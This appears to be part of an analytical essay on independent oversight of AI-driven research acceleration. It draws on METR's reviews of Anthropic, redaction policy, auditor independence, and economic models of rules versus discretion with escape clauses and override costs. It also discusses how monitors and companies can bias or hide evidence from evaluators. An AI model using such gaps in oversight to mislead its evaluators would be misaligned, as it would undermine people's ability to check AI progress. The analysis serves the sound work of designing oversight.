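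The label helped users, since a newspaper reader cannot judge a survey's sample. But the regulator acted late. Published response rates had been falling for years, and the producer, not the regulator, eventually stopped the series. The OSR also could not supply the interviewers the survey lacked. In November 2024 the governor of the Bank of England was still complaining about the quality of the figures. A separate inquiry by Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, traced many of the problems to how the statistics office was managed, including its leaders' reluctance to hear bad news. Someone who checks only methods can easily miss such a cause.

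The OSR also belongs to the same authority as the office it criticises. Its head reports to the authority's board rather than to the National Statistician, which gives it some independence, but the board answers for both bodies.

### A visitor to the Bank of England

British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above what the Bank of England had forecast. In July 2023 the Bank's board of directors asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. The Bank published the review in April 2024.

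Bernanke's review of the Bank of England's forecasting found that its most serious faults were ones no outsider could have found in the published figures. Staff were working with outdated software and a main economic model with significant shortcomings, and they made so many adjustments to the results that it was hard to learn from past errors. Most critics had blamed the Bank for its inaccurate forecasts, but Bernanke concluded that its accuracy had worsened about as much as that of other central banks and outside forecasters, since all of them had faced the same shocks.

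Bernanke made 12 recommendations, including rebuilding the models and data systems, routinely evaluating past forecasts, publishing alternative scenarios, and dropping the fan charts that the Bank had used since the 1990s to show uncertainty. The Bank committed to acting on all 12. It began to organise its reports around scenarios for inflation, and since November 2025 the published minutes have included each rate-setter's own explanation of their vote. The new models and systems were bound to take years.

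The Bank commissioned this review and limited it to forecasting and communication, so Bernanke did not judge whether interest rates had been too low. But the Bank could not damage his reputation, and he did not need it to invite him back. The drawback is that a visiting reviewer does not stay to see whether problems are fixed. David Stockton, a former research director at the Federal Reserve, had reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2012, and 12 years later Bernanke still found its basic forecasting tools inadequate.

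### What METR found in a survey of 16 people

In AI, the most detailed published methodology review is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Its models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

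The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was one in a thousand, so a company can't use the answers to show that the risk is very low.

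Five of the 16 participants first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Some of the five may well have misread the question, but if people misread it in both directions, a company that checks only the worrying answers will correct only the errors that make its model look dangerous. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the exchanges. One of them had never directly answered the question, which caused the miscount. METR learned this from correspondence with the company, and readers could not have learned it from the published report.

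The survey's wording also favored ruling out the danger level. Anthropic told staff at the top of the survey that it was a main input for "ruling out" that level, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees can judge AI's effect on their own work, based on its experience running controlled trials on programmers, and objected that Anthropic had ignored accelerations short of full automation.

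METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field during months of public use. The second kind of evidence took time to accumulate. METR received the confidential material on 6 March and published its review on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. A monitor that wants its warnings checked before anyone has to act on them needs a reviewer who works faster or starts earlier.

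Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but did not, and it removed nothing. METR published two versions of the review, one on the report as Anthropic had issued it and one that allowed for expected corrections, and recommended the first to readers. If METR had published only the second, both the miscount and the error would have disappeared from the review's main text.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

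The autumn assessment was larger. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's team inside the company amounted to roughly 2.5 full-time staff and stayed from 12 August to 29 October 2026, which comes to around half a year of one person's time. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no money for the work, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which AI companies sell use of their models), which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

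This time METR made its own estimate of the acceleration as well as checking Anthropic's reasoning. According to Brinsa, METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions, while Anthropic controlled the evidence. The company gave more access than METR had expected, but it could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it learned about them from records and from the people who had built them.

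Halfway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on the subject, so the company was not suppressing a finding. But a reviewer cannot expose a departure in an area the company has closed, and the public knows this check was dropped only because METR disclosed it.

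Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment before publication. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR did both. It shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A table in the assessment lists what METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

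Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious argument, because if research is already moving dangerously fast, a public account of how one company achieved that speed could make the danger worse. The argument also suits a company with competitors. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and told readers that they would have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it.

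The terms of outside evaluation have been changing quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic set out its approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It asks evaluators to have expertise in how tests of advanced models can go wrong and to hold no equity in the company they assess. Besides METR, it is working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

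Under new rules described in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gives up its veto over publication. It may demand redactions only in narrow categories it has defined beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

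| Engagement | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report (May 2026) | The report, a confidential supplement and correspondence | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment (20 October) | The company's internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
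| Assessment of acceleration (5 November) | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the key evidence |
| Policy announced on 15 October | Access similar to an employee's | Redaction in preset categories, no veto | Depends on future reports |

The right METR described in November was much broader than the one Anthropic announced in October. The assessment began two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. Jurkovic and colleagues, whose October review also predated the new policy, expected different terms in future. Outsiders cannot tell how narrow the new categories are in practice until METR publishes a report under them. "Model architecture", for example, could cover only a diagram or most of what makes a model good.

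Anthropic redacted nothing when METR had seen little, but redacted a great deal when METR had seen a lot. A company can avoid redactions by showing the reviewer nothing sensitive, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness.

### What can a reader infer from a redaction?

Suppose again that the prior probability of self-accelerating progress is 0.3. An evaluator looks for decisive evidence and finds it half the time, whether or not progress is self-accelerating. The company wants to avoid alarm, so it removes all the alarming evidence. It also removes 40% of the reassuring evidence for genuine commercial reasons. For now, assume the evaluator may publish only the evidence, not its own conclusions.

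The company removes alarming evidence in 15 of 100 cases and reassuring evidence in 14. The evaluator finds nothing in another 50, 15 of which are self-accelerating.

| What the reader sees | Cases | Self-accelerating | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and redactions are secret | 79 | 30 | 0.38 |
| A disclosed redaction | 29 | 15 | 0.52 |
| A statement that the evaluator found nothing and no redaction took place | 50 | 15 | 0.30 |

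If redactions are secret, an audience that acts at a threshold of 0.5 never acts when it sees nothing. Once the evaluator can disclose redactions, the audience acts on them, and the company no longer benefits from making bad news look like no news.

The inference depends on why the company redacts. If the company had removed 40% of both kinds of evidence, 6 of the 20 redacted cases would be self-accelerating, and the belief would stay at 0.3. Redaction categories fixed in advance push a company towards treating both kinds alike, because they apply whatever the evidence shows. A right to redact "any non-public information" does not create this pressure. It also helps if the evaluator has the right to call a redaction unjustified and is willing to use it.

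Anthropic's stated reason may itself be evidence of acceleration, even if the company is sincere, because a company that has found a way to go faster is more likely to have details that could help competitors do the same. The evidence is weak, since AI companies guarded their training methods long before anyone suspected an acceleration.

In the real case, METR was free to state its conclusion, so readers did not have to guess it from the gaps, but the redactions removed the evidence they needed to check it. A sceptic can redo the analysis when the evidence is public, as several people did with METR's benchmark chart, but otherwise has to estimate METR's own χ. In the 0.3 example, the audience should act on METR's alarm only if it thinks METR would have had at least a 4/7 chance of reporting calm if it had found calm.

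Mowshowitz takes the public part of the assessment to be only what METR is allowed to show, and thinks the full case is stronger. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He may be giving the redacted evidence too much weight. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Brinsa adds that the team was not unanimous. Readers who assume that the redacted pages contain proof are guessing.

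### Is METR a real check?

The bluntest criticism comes from *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which argues that METR is not a meaningful check and faults its independence, size and lack of authority. The essay appeared in September, before METR published the assessment.

Gyges questions METR's independence, starting from METR's own disclosures. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts tokens, which are their main product. Gyges also points out that the funder Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, supported the organisation from which METR split off and later funded a RAND programme that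 gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof.

METR's own account of an earlier project is more damaging than these conjectures. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships with companies affected the pilot's design and some of its judgment calls. It offered participants a "silent exit option", set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices are understandable in a pilot that companies could refuse to join, but they all favour the companies. If a company can leave unannounced, readers can infer nothing from its absence.

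A reviewer who is too close to a company will be too ready to reassure, so readers have more reason to believe such a reviewer when it raises an alarm. In November METR openly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, which a captive evaluator would be unlikely to do. If Gyges is right about the friendships, readers should discount METR's all-clears rather than its warnings.

There are also reasons to suspect the opposite bias. METR exists to study dangerous capabilities, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments, which it plans to use partly to track AI systems that improve themselves. An organisation with that mission might be quick to see acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, however, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which counts against this bias. Anthropic would not necessarily have disliked the result either, since Amodei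 was already arguing publicly that AI was speeding up AI research and that the industry should slow down.

The complaint about staff numbers is stronger. METR has told the press that it employs about 35 people, while Anthropic employs thousands. The new funding allows METR to hire, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff were working with internal access by October. Six people can check one company's argument about one question, but they cannot monitor the company day to day, which was part of the role Amodei proposed when he compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors.

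METR also lacks a bank supervisor's authority. The law requires a bank to accept its supervisors, but Anthropic invited METR and can stop inviting it. Bot Mutiny notes METR's own warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Without legal powers, METR could still publish an unwelcome conclusion in the November report, but it could not insist on the compute check or print its best evidence. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, which would at least stop the company from deciding whether to hold one.

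### Who reviews the reviewer?

An evaluator that asks readers to trust its judgment becomes a monitor with its own discretion. METR took some precautions when one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, which helps, and had someone without the conflict check that person's work, though the checker also worked for METR.

Accountancy faced this problem after Enron's collapse in 2001 damaged confidence in auditors. The following year, Congress passed a law creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms annually and smaller ones at least every three years. The same law requires a company's lead audit partner to hand over after five years. In Gujarat, the researchers more simply sent someone else to repeat a sample of the measurements. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head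 of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly argued about Anthropic's new arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Repeating METR's estimate would take a second evaluator with the same access, because the published material is not enough. If two reviewers each expose 60% of false alarms and err independently, they expose 84% between them, which raises a monitor's χ from 0.5 to 0.92. They would not err independently if they shared funders, friends and an office, or if the company selected the data for both. METR said of its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game them, and the same doctored file can mislead two reviewers. The second reviewer should therefore come from outside the first's professional circle and have some power to ask for records that the first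 did not see.

A legislature could play part of that role. Mowshowitz suggests Congress should see the unredacted report, and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Members could test METR's conclusions against the evidence without publishing trade secrets, if they had staff who could understand the evidence and keep it secure. Security is a constraint for evaluators too. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

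Another check would be to give each redaction an expiry date. The Federal Reserve releases the transcripts of its rate-setting meetings after about five years, so members know that historians will eventually compare what they said in private with what they told the public. Training methods lose their commercial value much sooner than that, so redactions could expire after perhaps 18 months unless an outside arbiter agreed to extend them. METR would then know that other researchers would eventually see the evidence and judge its interpretation, and Anthropic would know that they would also judge what it had chosen to hide.

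## How much room should be left for judgment when something unforeseen happens?

A reviewer can confirm that a monitor followed its rule, but following the rule may be a mistake in circumstances that nobody considered when writing it. If the monitor can set the rule aside at will, however, the rule does not commit it to anything, because the monitor can ignore it whenever the result is inconvenient.

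Economists have debated this trade-off in central banking for decades. *The Veil of Discretion* (Clement, 2004) traces the argument to 1936, when Henry Simons of the University of Chicago urged legislators to bind monetary authorities by law so that businesses would not have to gamble on future policy. Milton Friedman later added that central bankers cannot judge the size or timing of their interventions well enough, and that politicians will press them to stimulate the economy before elections. Even if both arguments are right, a wise, well-informed and public-spirited central banker could still do better without a rule.

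### Why good intentions are not enough

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even a central bank that wants exactly what society wants, low inflation and low unemployment, gains from being bound by a rule. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected.

Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, use a version that is easy to solve. Leaving aside economic shocks, society's loss is

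*x*²/2 − *k*(*x* − *x*ᵉ),

where *x* is inflation, *x*ᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages, and *k* is the value of the extra output that surprise inflation brings. Once wages are fixed, the bank does best by choosing *x* = *k*, whatever people expected. But people can work this out, so they expect *k* from the start. The surprise disappears, output does not rise, and society is left with a loss of *k*²/2. If *k* is 4, it gets 4% inflation for nothing. A bank that could not depart from zero inflation would have the same output and no loss.

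The problem arises because people act first, based on what they expect the authority to do later. Kydland and Prescott find that choosing the best policy afresh each period is optimal only if those earlier decisions don't depend on later policy, or don't affect society's welfare. In their flood plain example, a government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but people build them because they foresee that the government will want to protect the houses with dams once they exist.

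An evaluator faces the flood-plain problem when companies act on their expectations of how it will report. If a developer expects the evaluator to relax its danger threshold once a valuable model has crossed it, the developer has less reason to hold back or to prepare safeguards. When the time comes, the evaluator may sincerely believe that relaxing the threshold is the best remaining choice.

In other ways, a monitor differs from the central bank in this model. The bank shares society's goals, but many monitors want their audience to act, or not to act, regardless of the evidence. The bank also changes the economy directly, and anyone can look up the resulting inflation rate. A monitor works only by changing beliefs, and outsiders may never learn the true rate of AI progress.

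### How much discretion should private knowledge buy?

*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) gives the central bank private information about the state of the economy, which the bank in Kydland and Prescott's model lacks. Society would like the bank to use this information, but cannot tell whether a burst of inflation is justified or the bank has given in to the temptation to inflate.

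Their solution is a cap on inflation. The bank may choose any inflation rate up to the cap but may not exceed it, whatever private information it has. The bank should have less discretion the more severe the temptation is relative to the importance of that information, and none when the temptation is severe and the information is unimportant. According to Clement, they also found that complete discretion is never best, and that the cap should stay the same from one period to the next. The constant cap surprised Kehoe, because in most repeated relationships of this kind the best contract tightens after each misstep.

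The same logic applies to a simpler reporting problem. Suppose the true acceleration factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, and only the monitor knows it. The monitor wants its audience to believe a figure that is higher than the truth by a fixed amount. The audience takes the published number at face value, and its loss is the square of the error. Someone else can cap the number the monitor may publish.

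| Monitor's bias | Best cap | Average loss with the best cap | With full discretion | With no discretion (always publish 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 or more | 1.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 or more | 0.083 |

A monitor with a small bias should have almost complete freedom. At a bias of 0.4, the best cap does only slightly better than ignoring the monitor's knowledge, and at 0.5 or above, the audience gains nothing from that knowledge.

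Kehoe told Clement that readers had missed the point of the model. He wanted to show that anyone who favours discretion has to believe that the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) has important private information, though he did not believe this himself. Kenneth Rogoff and Bennett McCallum, who discussed the work at a Fed conference in 2003, also doubted that the Fed had such information, and criticised the model for depending on it.

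The assumption is much more plausible for an AI monitor. After its autumn assessment, METR knew a great deal that its readers didn't, because Anthropic had redacted it. By this reasoning, an AI monitor has a better claim to discretion than a central bank. But whoever sets the cap also has to know which way the monitor is biased, because a monitor that prefers calm needs a minimum instead of a maximum. Economists agree that central banks are tempted towards too much inflation, whereas the direction of an AI company's bias can depend on its audience.

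### Escape clauses

A cap of 1.6 prevents the monitor from reporting a true factor of 2. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) studies a remedy. In the paper, a decision-maker is better informed than the person who sets the rules but biased towards higher spending. The decision-maker can spend freely up to a threshold, or ask for an audit that reveals the truth and then spend the right amount.

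If audits are cheap enough, this threshold with an escape clause is the best possible rule. Audits also restrain decision-makers who never ask for one, since they cannot get a high budget by pretending to have an exceptional need. Auditing everyone is never worthwhile, however cheap audits are. When audits cost more, auditing only moderate requests can be better, but only if the rule-setter can commit to decisions that will look inefficient later. If the rule-setter cannot make that commitment, a threshold with an escape clause is best whenever auditing is worthwhile.

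Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, which Mihov and Sibert summarise, uses a penalty instead of an audit. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, and can override the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. In normal times, the penalty would outweigh the government's gain from an override, so the banker acts independently. After an extreme shock, the threat of an override becomes believable, and the banker responds to the shock to avoid being overridden. If the government can choose both the banker's preferences and the size of the penalty, this arrangement does better than a fully independent banker, whether that banker shares society's preferences or is stricter on inflation.

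Mihov and Sibert doubt that any government could choose either so precisely, and they point out that real escape clauses have vague triggers. The British Treasury may instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", and a government facing an election might call its circumstances extreme when they weren't. Germany dealt with a similar weakness in its limits on public borrowing. Halac and Yared explain that until 2010 the German government could exceed these limits if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The newer clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament has to approve both its use and a plan for repaying the excess borrowing.

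Leaving out an escape clause does not guarantee that people will keep the rule. Halac and Yared (2014) contrast formal escape clauses with the conduct of France and Germany, which informally abandoned their fiscal rules in 2003. A monitor that is not allowed to depart from its formula may also do so informally, by quietly redefining an input.

### What should an override cost?

Suppose a monitor publishes the acceleration factor given by a formula. In 90% of periods, the formula is exactly right. In the other 10%, something unforeseen raises the true factor by 1.5 without changing the formula's result, so the formula might give 1.5 when the true factor is 3. The monitor can see the true factor but wants its audience to believe a figure 0.4 higher. As before, the audience takes reports at face value, and its loss is the square of the error.

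| Arrangement | Error in ordinary periods (90%) | Error after a shift (10%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | 0 | 1.5 | 0.1 × 1.5² = 0.225 |
| Full discretion | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4² = 0.16 |
| Override only after a shift | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.016 |

With these numbers, full discretion does better than a rigid rule, because the rule's rare large errors do more harm than discretion's constant small ones. The rigid rule would be better if shifts happened less than about 7% of the time. Either way, a well-used override is far better than both.

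The monitor will use the override well if the penalty for using it is set correctly. Suppose the monitor's loss is the square of the gap between the published figure and the one it wants. In an ordinary period, the formula falls 0.4 short of what the monitor wants, so overriding it reduces the loss by 0.4² = 0.16. After a shift, the formula falls 1.9 short, and overriding it reduces the loss by 1.9² = 3.61. Any penalty between 0.16 and 3.61 makes the monitor keep to the formula in ordinary periods and depart from it after a shift. With a smaller penalty the monitor always overrides, which amounts to full discretion, and with a larger one it never does.

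The upper limit is more than twenty times the lower one, so whoever sets the cost doesn't need to be as precise as Lohmann. But the calculation assumes that surprises always go the way the monitor likes. Suppose a shift lowers the true factor by 1.5. The monitor would then want to publish a figure 1.1 below the formula's, and an override would save it only 1.21. At a cost of 2, the monitor would therefore announce every alarming surprise but no reassuring ones.

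The procedure for overriding a formula should depend on the direction of the override. Overrides towards the conclusion the monitor likes less can be allowed freely, because the monitor has no temptation to misuse them. A company that would rather not cause alarm should be able to report without formalities that things are worse than its formula indicates, but should face a demanding procedure before it reports that they are better.

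One reason to keep the penalty well below the upper limit is that it can burden the audience as well as the monitor. Damage to the monitor's reputation affects only the monitor, but a legislative hearing also takes up the audience's time. If the burden on the audience equals the burden on the monitor, a penalty of 1.44 gives a total expected loss of 0.16, no better than full discretion.

The assumption that the audience takes reports at face value also matters. An audience that knew the bias could subtract 0.4 from every discretionary report, but a monitor that expected this would add 0.8, and the audience would then have to subtract more. The result is cheap talk again, in which exact numbers are no longer informative.

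Kehoe has suggested requiring a central bank that exceeds its limit to explain itself to Congress, or requiring its committee to agree unanimously. He would reserve these exceptions for what he calls exotic events, such as stock market crashes and terrorist attacks, which are unusual but not unimaginable. He thinks that events nobody could have imagined are too rare to affect the design of a rule. That is harder to believe about AI, because researchers have a much shorter record to help them imagine what might go wrong.

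### The Taylor rule, and the attempt to give it legal force

The best-known rule in monetary policy has never bound anyone. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed the formula

interest rate = inflation + 2 + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap,

where the output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its sustainable level. With inflation at 2% and no gap, the interest rate should be 4%. Taylor offered it as a guide for policymakers and did not expect them to follow it mechanically.

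The Taylor rule, a formula for setting interest rates, has failed in some emergencies and been right in others. In a deep recession with inflation at 1% and output 6% below its sustainable level, it gives an interest rate of −0.5%. A popular variant that puts twice the weight on output gives −3.5%. Central banks cannot push rates that far below zero, and the formula doesn't cover what to do instead. During and after the 2008 financial crisis, the Fed had to improvise by buying bonds.

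A benchmark constrains a body's judgment only if the body cannot choose when to publish it. In early 2022, underlying American inflation was around 5% and output was close to its sustainable level. The Taylor rule, which calculates an interest rate from inflation and output, gave about 8.5%, but the Fed kept its rate near zero until mid-March. Inflation then proved more persistent than the Fed had expected. Since 2017, the Fed had compared its rate with the Taylor rule and several variants in most of its reports to Congress. It left the comparison out of the February 2022 report, when the gap was wide, and restored it in June.

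Republicans in Congress had tried to create a stronger obligation. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2015, and a broader financial bill with similar provisions in 2017. Both bills would have required the Fed to give Congress a formula for its interest-rate decisions and explain how it differed from the Taylor rule, which was written into the bills as the reference. Congress's auditors would have checked whether the Fed complied. The Fed could still have departed from its formula when market conditions changed, as long as it explained why. Janet Yellen, who then chaired the Fed, strongly opposed the 2015 bill, and neither bill passed the Senate.

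Critics of such rules point to the crises. Clement reports a 2004 speech in which Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, called rules "helpful adjuncts" to policy but inadequate at crucial moments. Yellen said at the same event that the Fed under Greenspan had probably contributed most when it departed from the rule. The bills' escape clause partly answers this objection. A more serious objection is that Congress would have written the reference formula into law, including its weights and its assumption that the normal interest rate is 2% above inflation. Economists' estimates of that rate have since changed. An AI monitor could get most of the benefit by choosing its own reference formula and promising to publish the comparison in every report.

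### A threshold that lasted eight months

The Bank of England tried a more definite promise in August 2013. Its Monetary Policy Committee said that it would not consider raising its interest rate from 0.5% until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%. As the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013) explain, three "knockouts" would end the promise early:

- The committee thought it more likely than not that inflation would be at least 2.5% in 18 to 24 months' time.
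- People's expectations of inflation over the medium term were no longer "sufficiently well anchored".
- The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that low interest rates posed a significant threat to financial stability.

The rate-setters would judge the first two knockout conditions themselves and leave the third to a separate committee. Only the first contained a number, which applied to the rate-setters' own forecast. The Bank of England's *BoE provides explicit guidance regarding the future conduct of monetary policy* (2013) says that meeting any of the conditions would restore the rate-setters' discretion but not necessarily lead to an immediate rate rise.

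The Bank expected the promise to last about three years, because its August forecast had unemployment staying above 7% until the summer of 2016. By November, it saw a two-in-five chance of reaching that threshold by the end of 2014, according to City AM's *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast*. In February 2014 it expected unemployment to reach 7% by spring, and in April official figures showed it at 6.9%.

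None of the three exceptions covered what happened, because all were reasons to consider raising rates before unemployment reached 7%. Instead, unemployment reached 7% early, while inflation was at its target and the economy still did not seem to need higher rates. In its February overview, reproduced in beSpacific's *Bank of England* (2014), the Bank explained that employment had grown exceptionally fast without a matching recovery in productivity. The committee had used unemployment to measure the economy's spare capacity, and the relationship between the two had changed.

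The Bank kept its promise and did not raise rates until November 2017, but it replaced the threshold with vaguer guidance. Central Banking's *Bank of England unveils forward guidance 'phase two'* describes new guidance about using up spare capacity over two to three years, supported by forecasts for a range of indicators. This probably described the economy better, but outsiders could no longer check one number to see whether the condition had been met.

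A monitor of AI progress could easily make the same mistake. It might measure acceleration by the share of code that AI writes, and list exceptions for faulty data and contaminated benchmarks. Then AI might write nearly all the code while human decisions about which experiments to run still held back progress. The indicator would have reached its threshold for a reason none of the exceptions covered. The monitor should therefore decide beforehand what it must say if the indicator reaches the threshold, and keep the measurement separate from the conclusion. "The indicator has reached 90%" would remain true and useful even if "AI research has sped up dramatically" turned out to be false.

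### When experts read the same data differently

Central bankers mostly accept the same definition of inflation even when they disagree about interest rates, but people who study AI research have no comparable agreement about what the evidence means. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop for researchers from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation would proceed.

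| Model | As AI takes over more of the research |
|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement makes the next one easier, and early bottlenecks soon give way |
| Fizzle | Automation continues, but yields too little new progress to sustain itself |
| Amdahl's law | The tasks that AI can't do limit the overall pace |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution |

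Under Amdahl's law, from computer science, if AI makes 80% of research work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process takes 28% of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up could not exceed 5. Someone who accepts this model would find the 80% figure reassuring, but someone who expects an intelligence explosion would find it alarming, because they would expect AI to speed up the remaining 20% next.

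Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute, because each side can explain away contrary evidence. If AI models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics see a lack of general intelligence, while others blame poor software tools, which they expect to improve soon. If models automate more tasks, sceptics reply that these were the easy ones to specify and check. The participants still wanted better indicators, and some might help to distinguish between the competing accounts. For example, if researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, that would be evidence for the expanding pie.

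Even a single figure from a single company can support very different conclusions. Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before led Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, to estimate in July 2026 what this meant for the pace of research. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives an increase in the researcher's output of

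8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Overall progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the speed-up of research grows with labour to the power 0.55, so a 2.8-fold increase in a researcher's output gives an overall speed-up of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. Kwa adds that AI may write longer code for the same purpose. If it writes nearly twice as many lines as a person would, and speeds up routine code more than important code, a researcher's output increases by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.1. The lower figure gives an overall speed-up of 1.4.

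An eightfold increase in code is compatible with an acceleration by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 under one researcher's assumptions, though Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with those assumptions. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was "well short of" an AI-driven doubling of its overall pace. That is compatible with Kwa's view that AI had more than doubled researchers' output.

Kwa also shows how a rule can miss what it was written to detect. Anthropic's threshold excludes the effect of extra computing power. If the company's computing power grew eightfold over two years while AI raised researchers' output 3.5 times, progress would be about five times as fast when the threshold was only just reached. A monitor that followed the wording would report a factor of two. The exclusion usefully separates a feedback loop from ordinary spending, but a government working out how long it has to prepare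 would want to know about the factor of five.

### Where does assistance end and self-improvement begin?

A rule could avoid some of these calculations by naming the event that triggers it, such as AI starting to improve itself, but experts disagree about whether that has already happened. Toner and colleagues describe some people who see AI's present role in research as the early stage of a feedback loop, and others who compare it to the move from paper to digital spreadsheets. Programmers have long used computers to build better computers, and nobody calls a spelling checker self-improving when its developers use it to write their documentation. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

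One proposed definition shows how hard it is to turn the distinction into a test. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) says that AI has automated most of a laboratory's research when giving up AI agents would reduce productivity more than dismissing half of its engineers and researchers. This captures an important idea without depending on any benchmark. But a company would have to do both to be certain, so in practice someone has to estimate the effects. The estimate would also change as staff adapted, because researchers who had forgotten how to work without AI would lose more from giving it up, even if the AI had not improved.

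Their second threshold is more quantitative. AI agents reach it if they can improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. Nobody could safely test this directly either. Clymer and colleagues sensibly call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". A monitor can use such definitions to decide what to look for, but it needs more measurable indicators to decide when to raise an alarm.

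After a stock market crash, a central bank and its critics agree that something exceptional has happened. But when an AI monitor overrides its formula, people who hold a different model of AI progress may deny that anything surprising happened. The monitor can reduce this problem by asking experts from each camp, before it collects the data, what results they expect and what would change their minds. A result that one camp predicted and the other ruled out is much better grounds for an override than one that both can explain afterwards.

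### Ways to discipline an override

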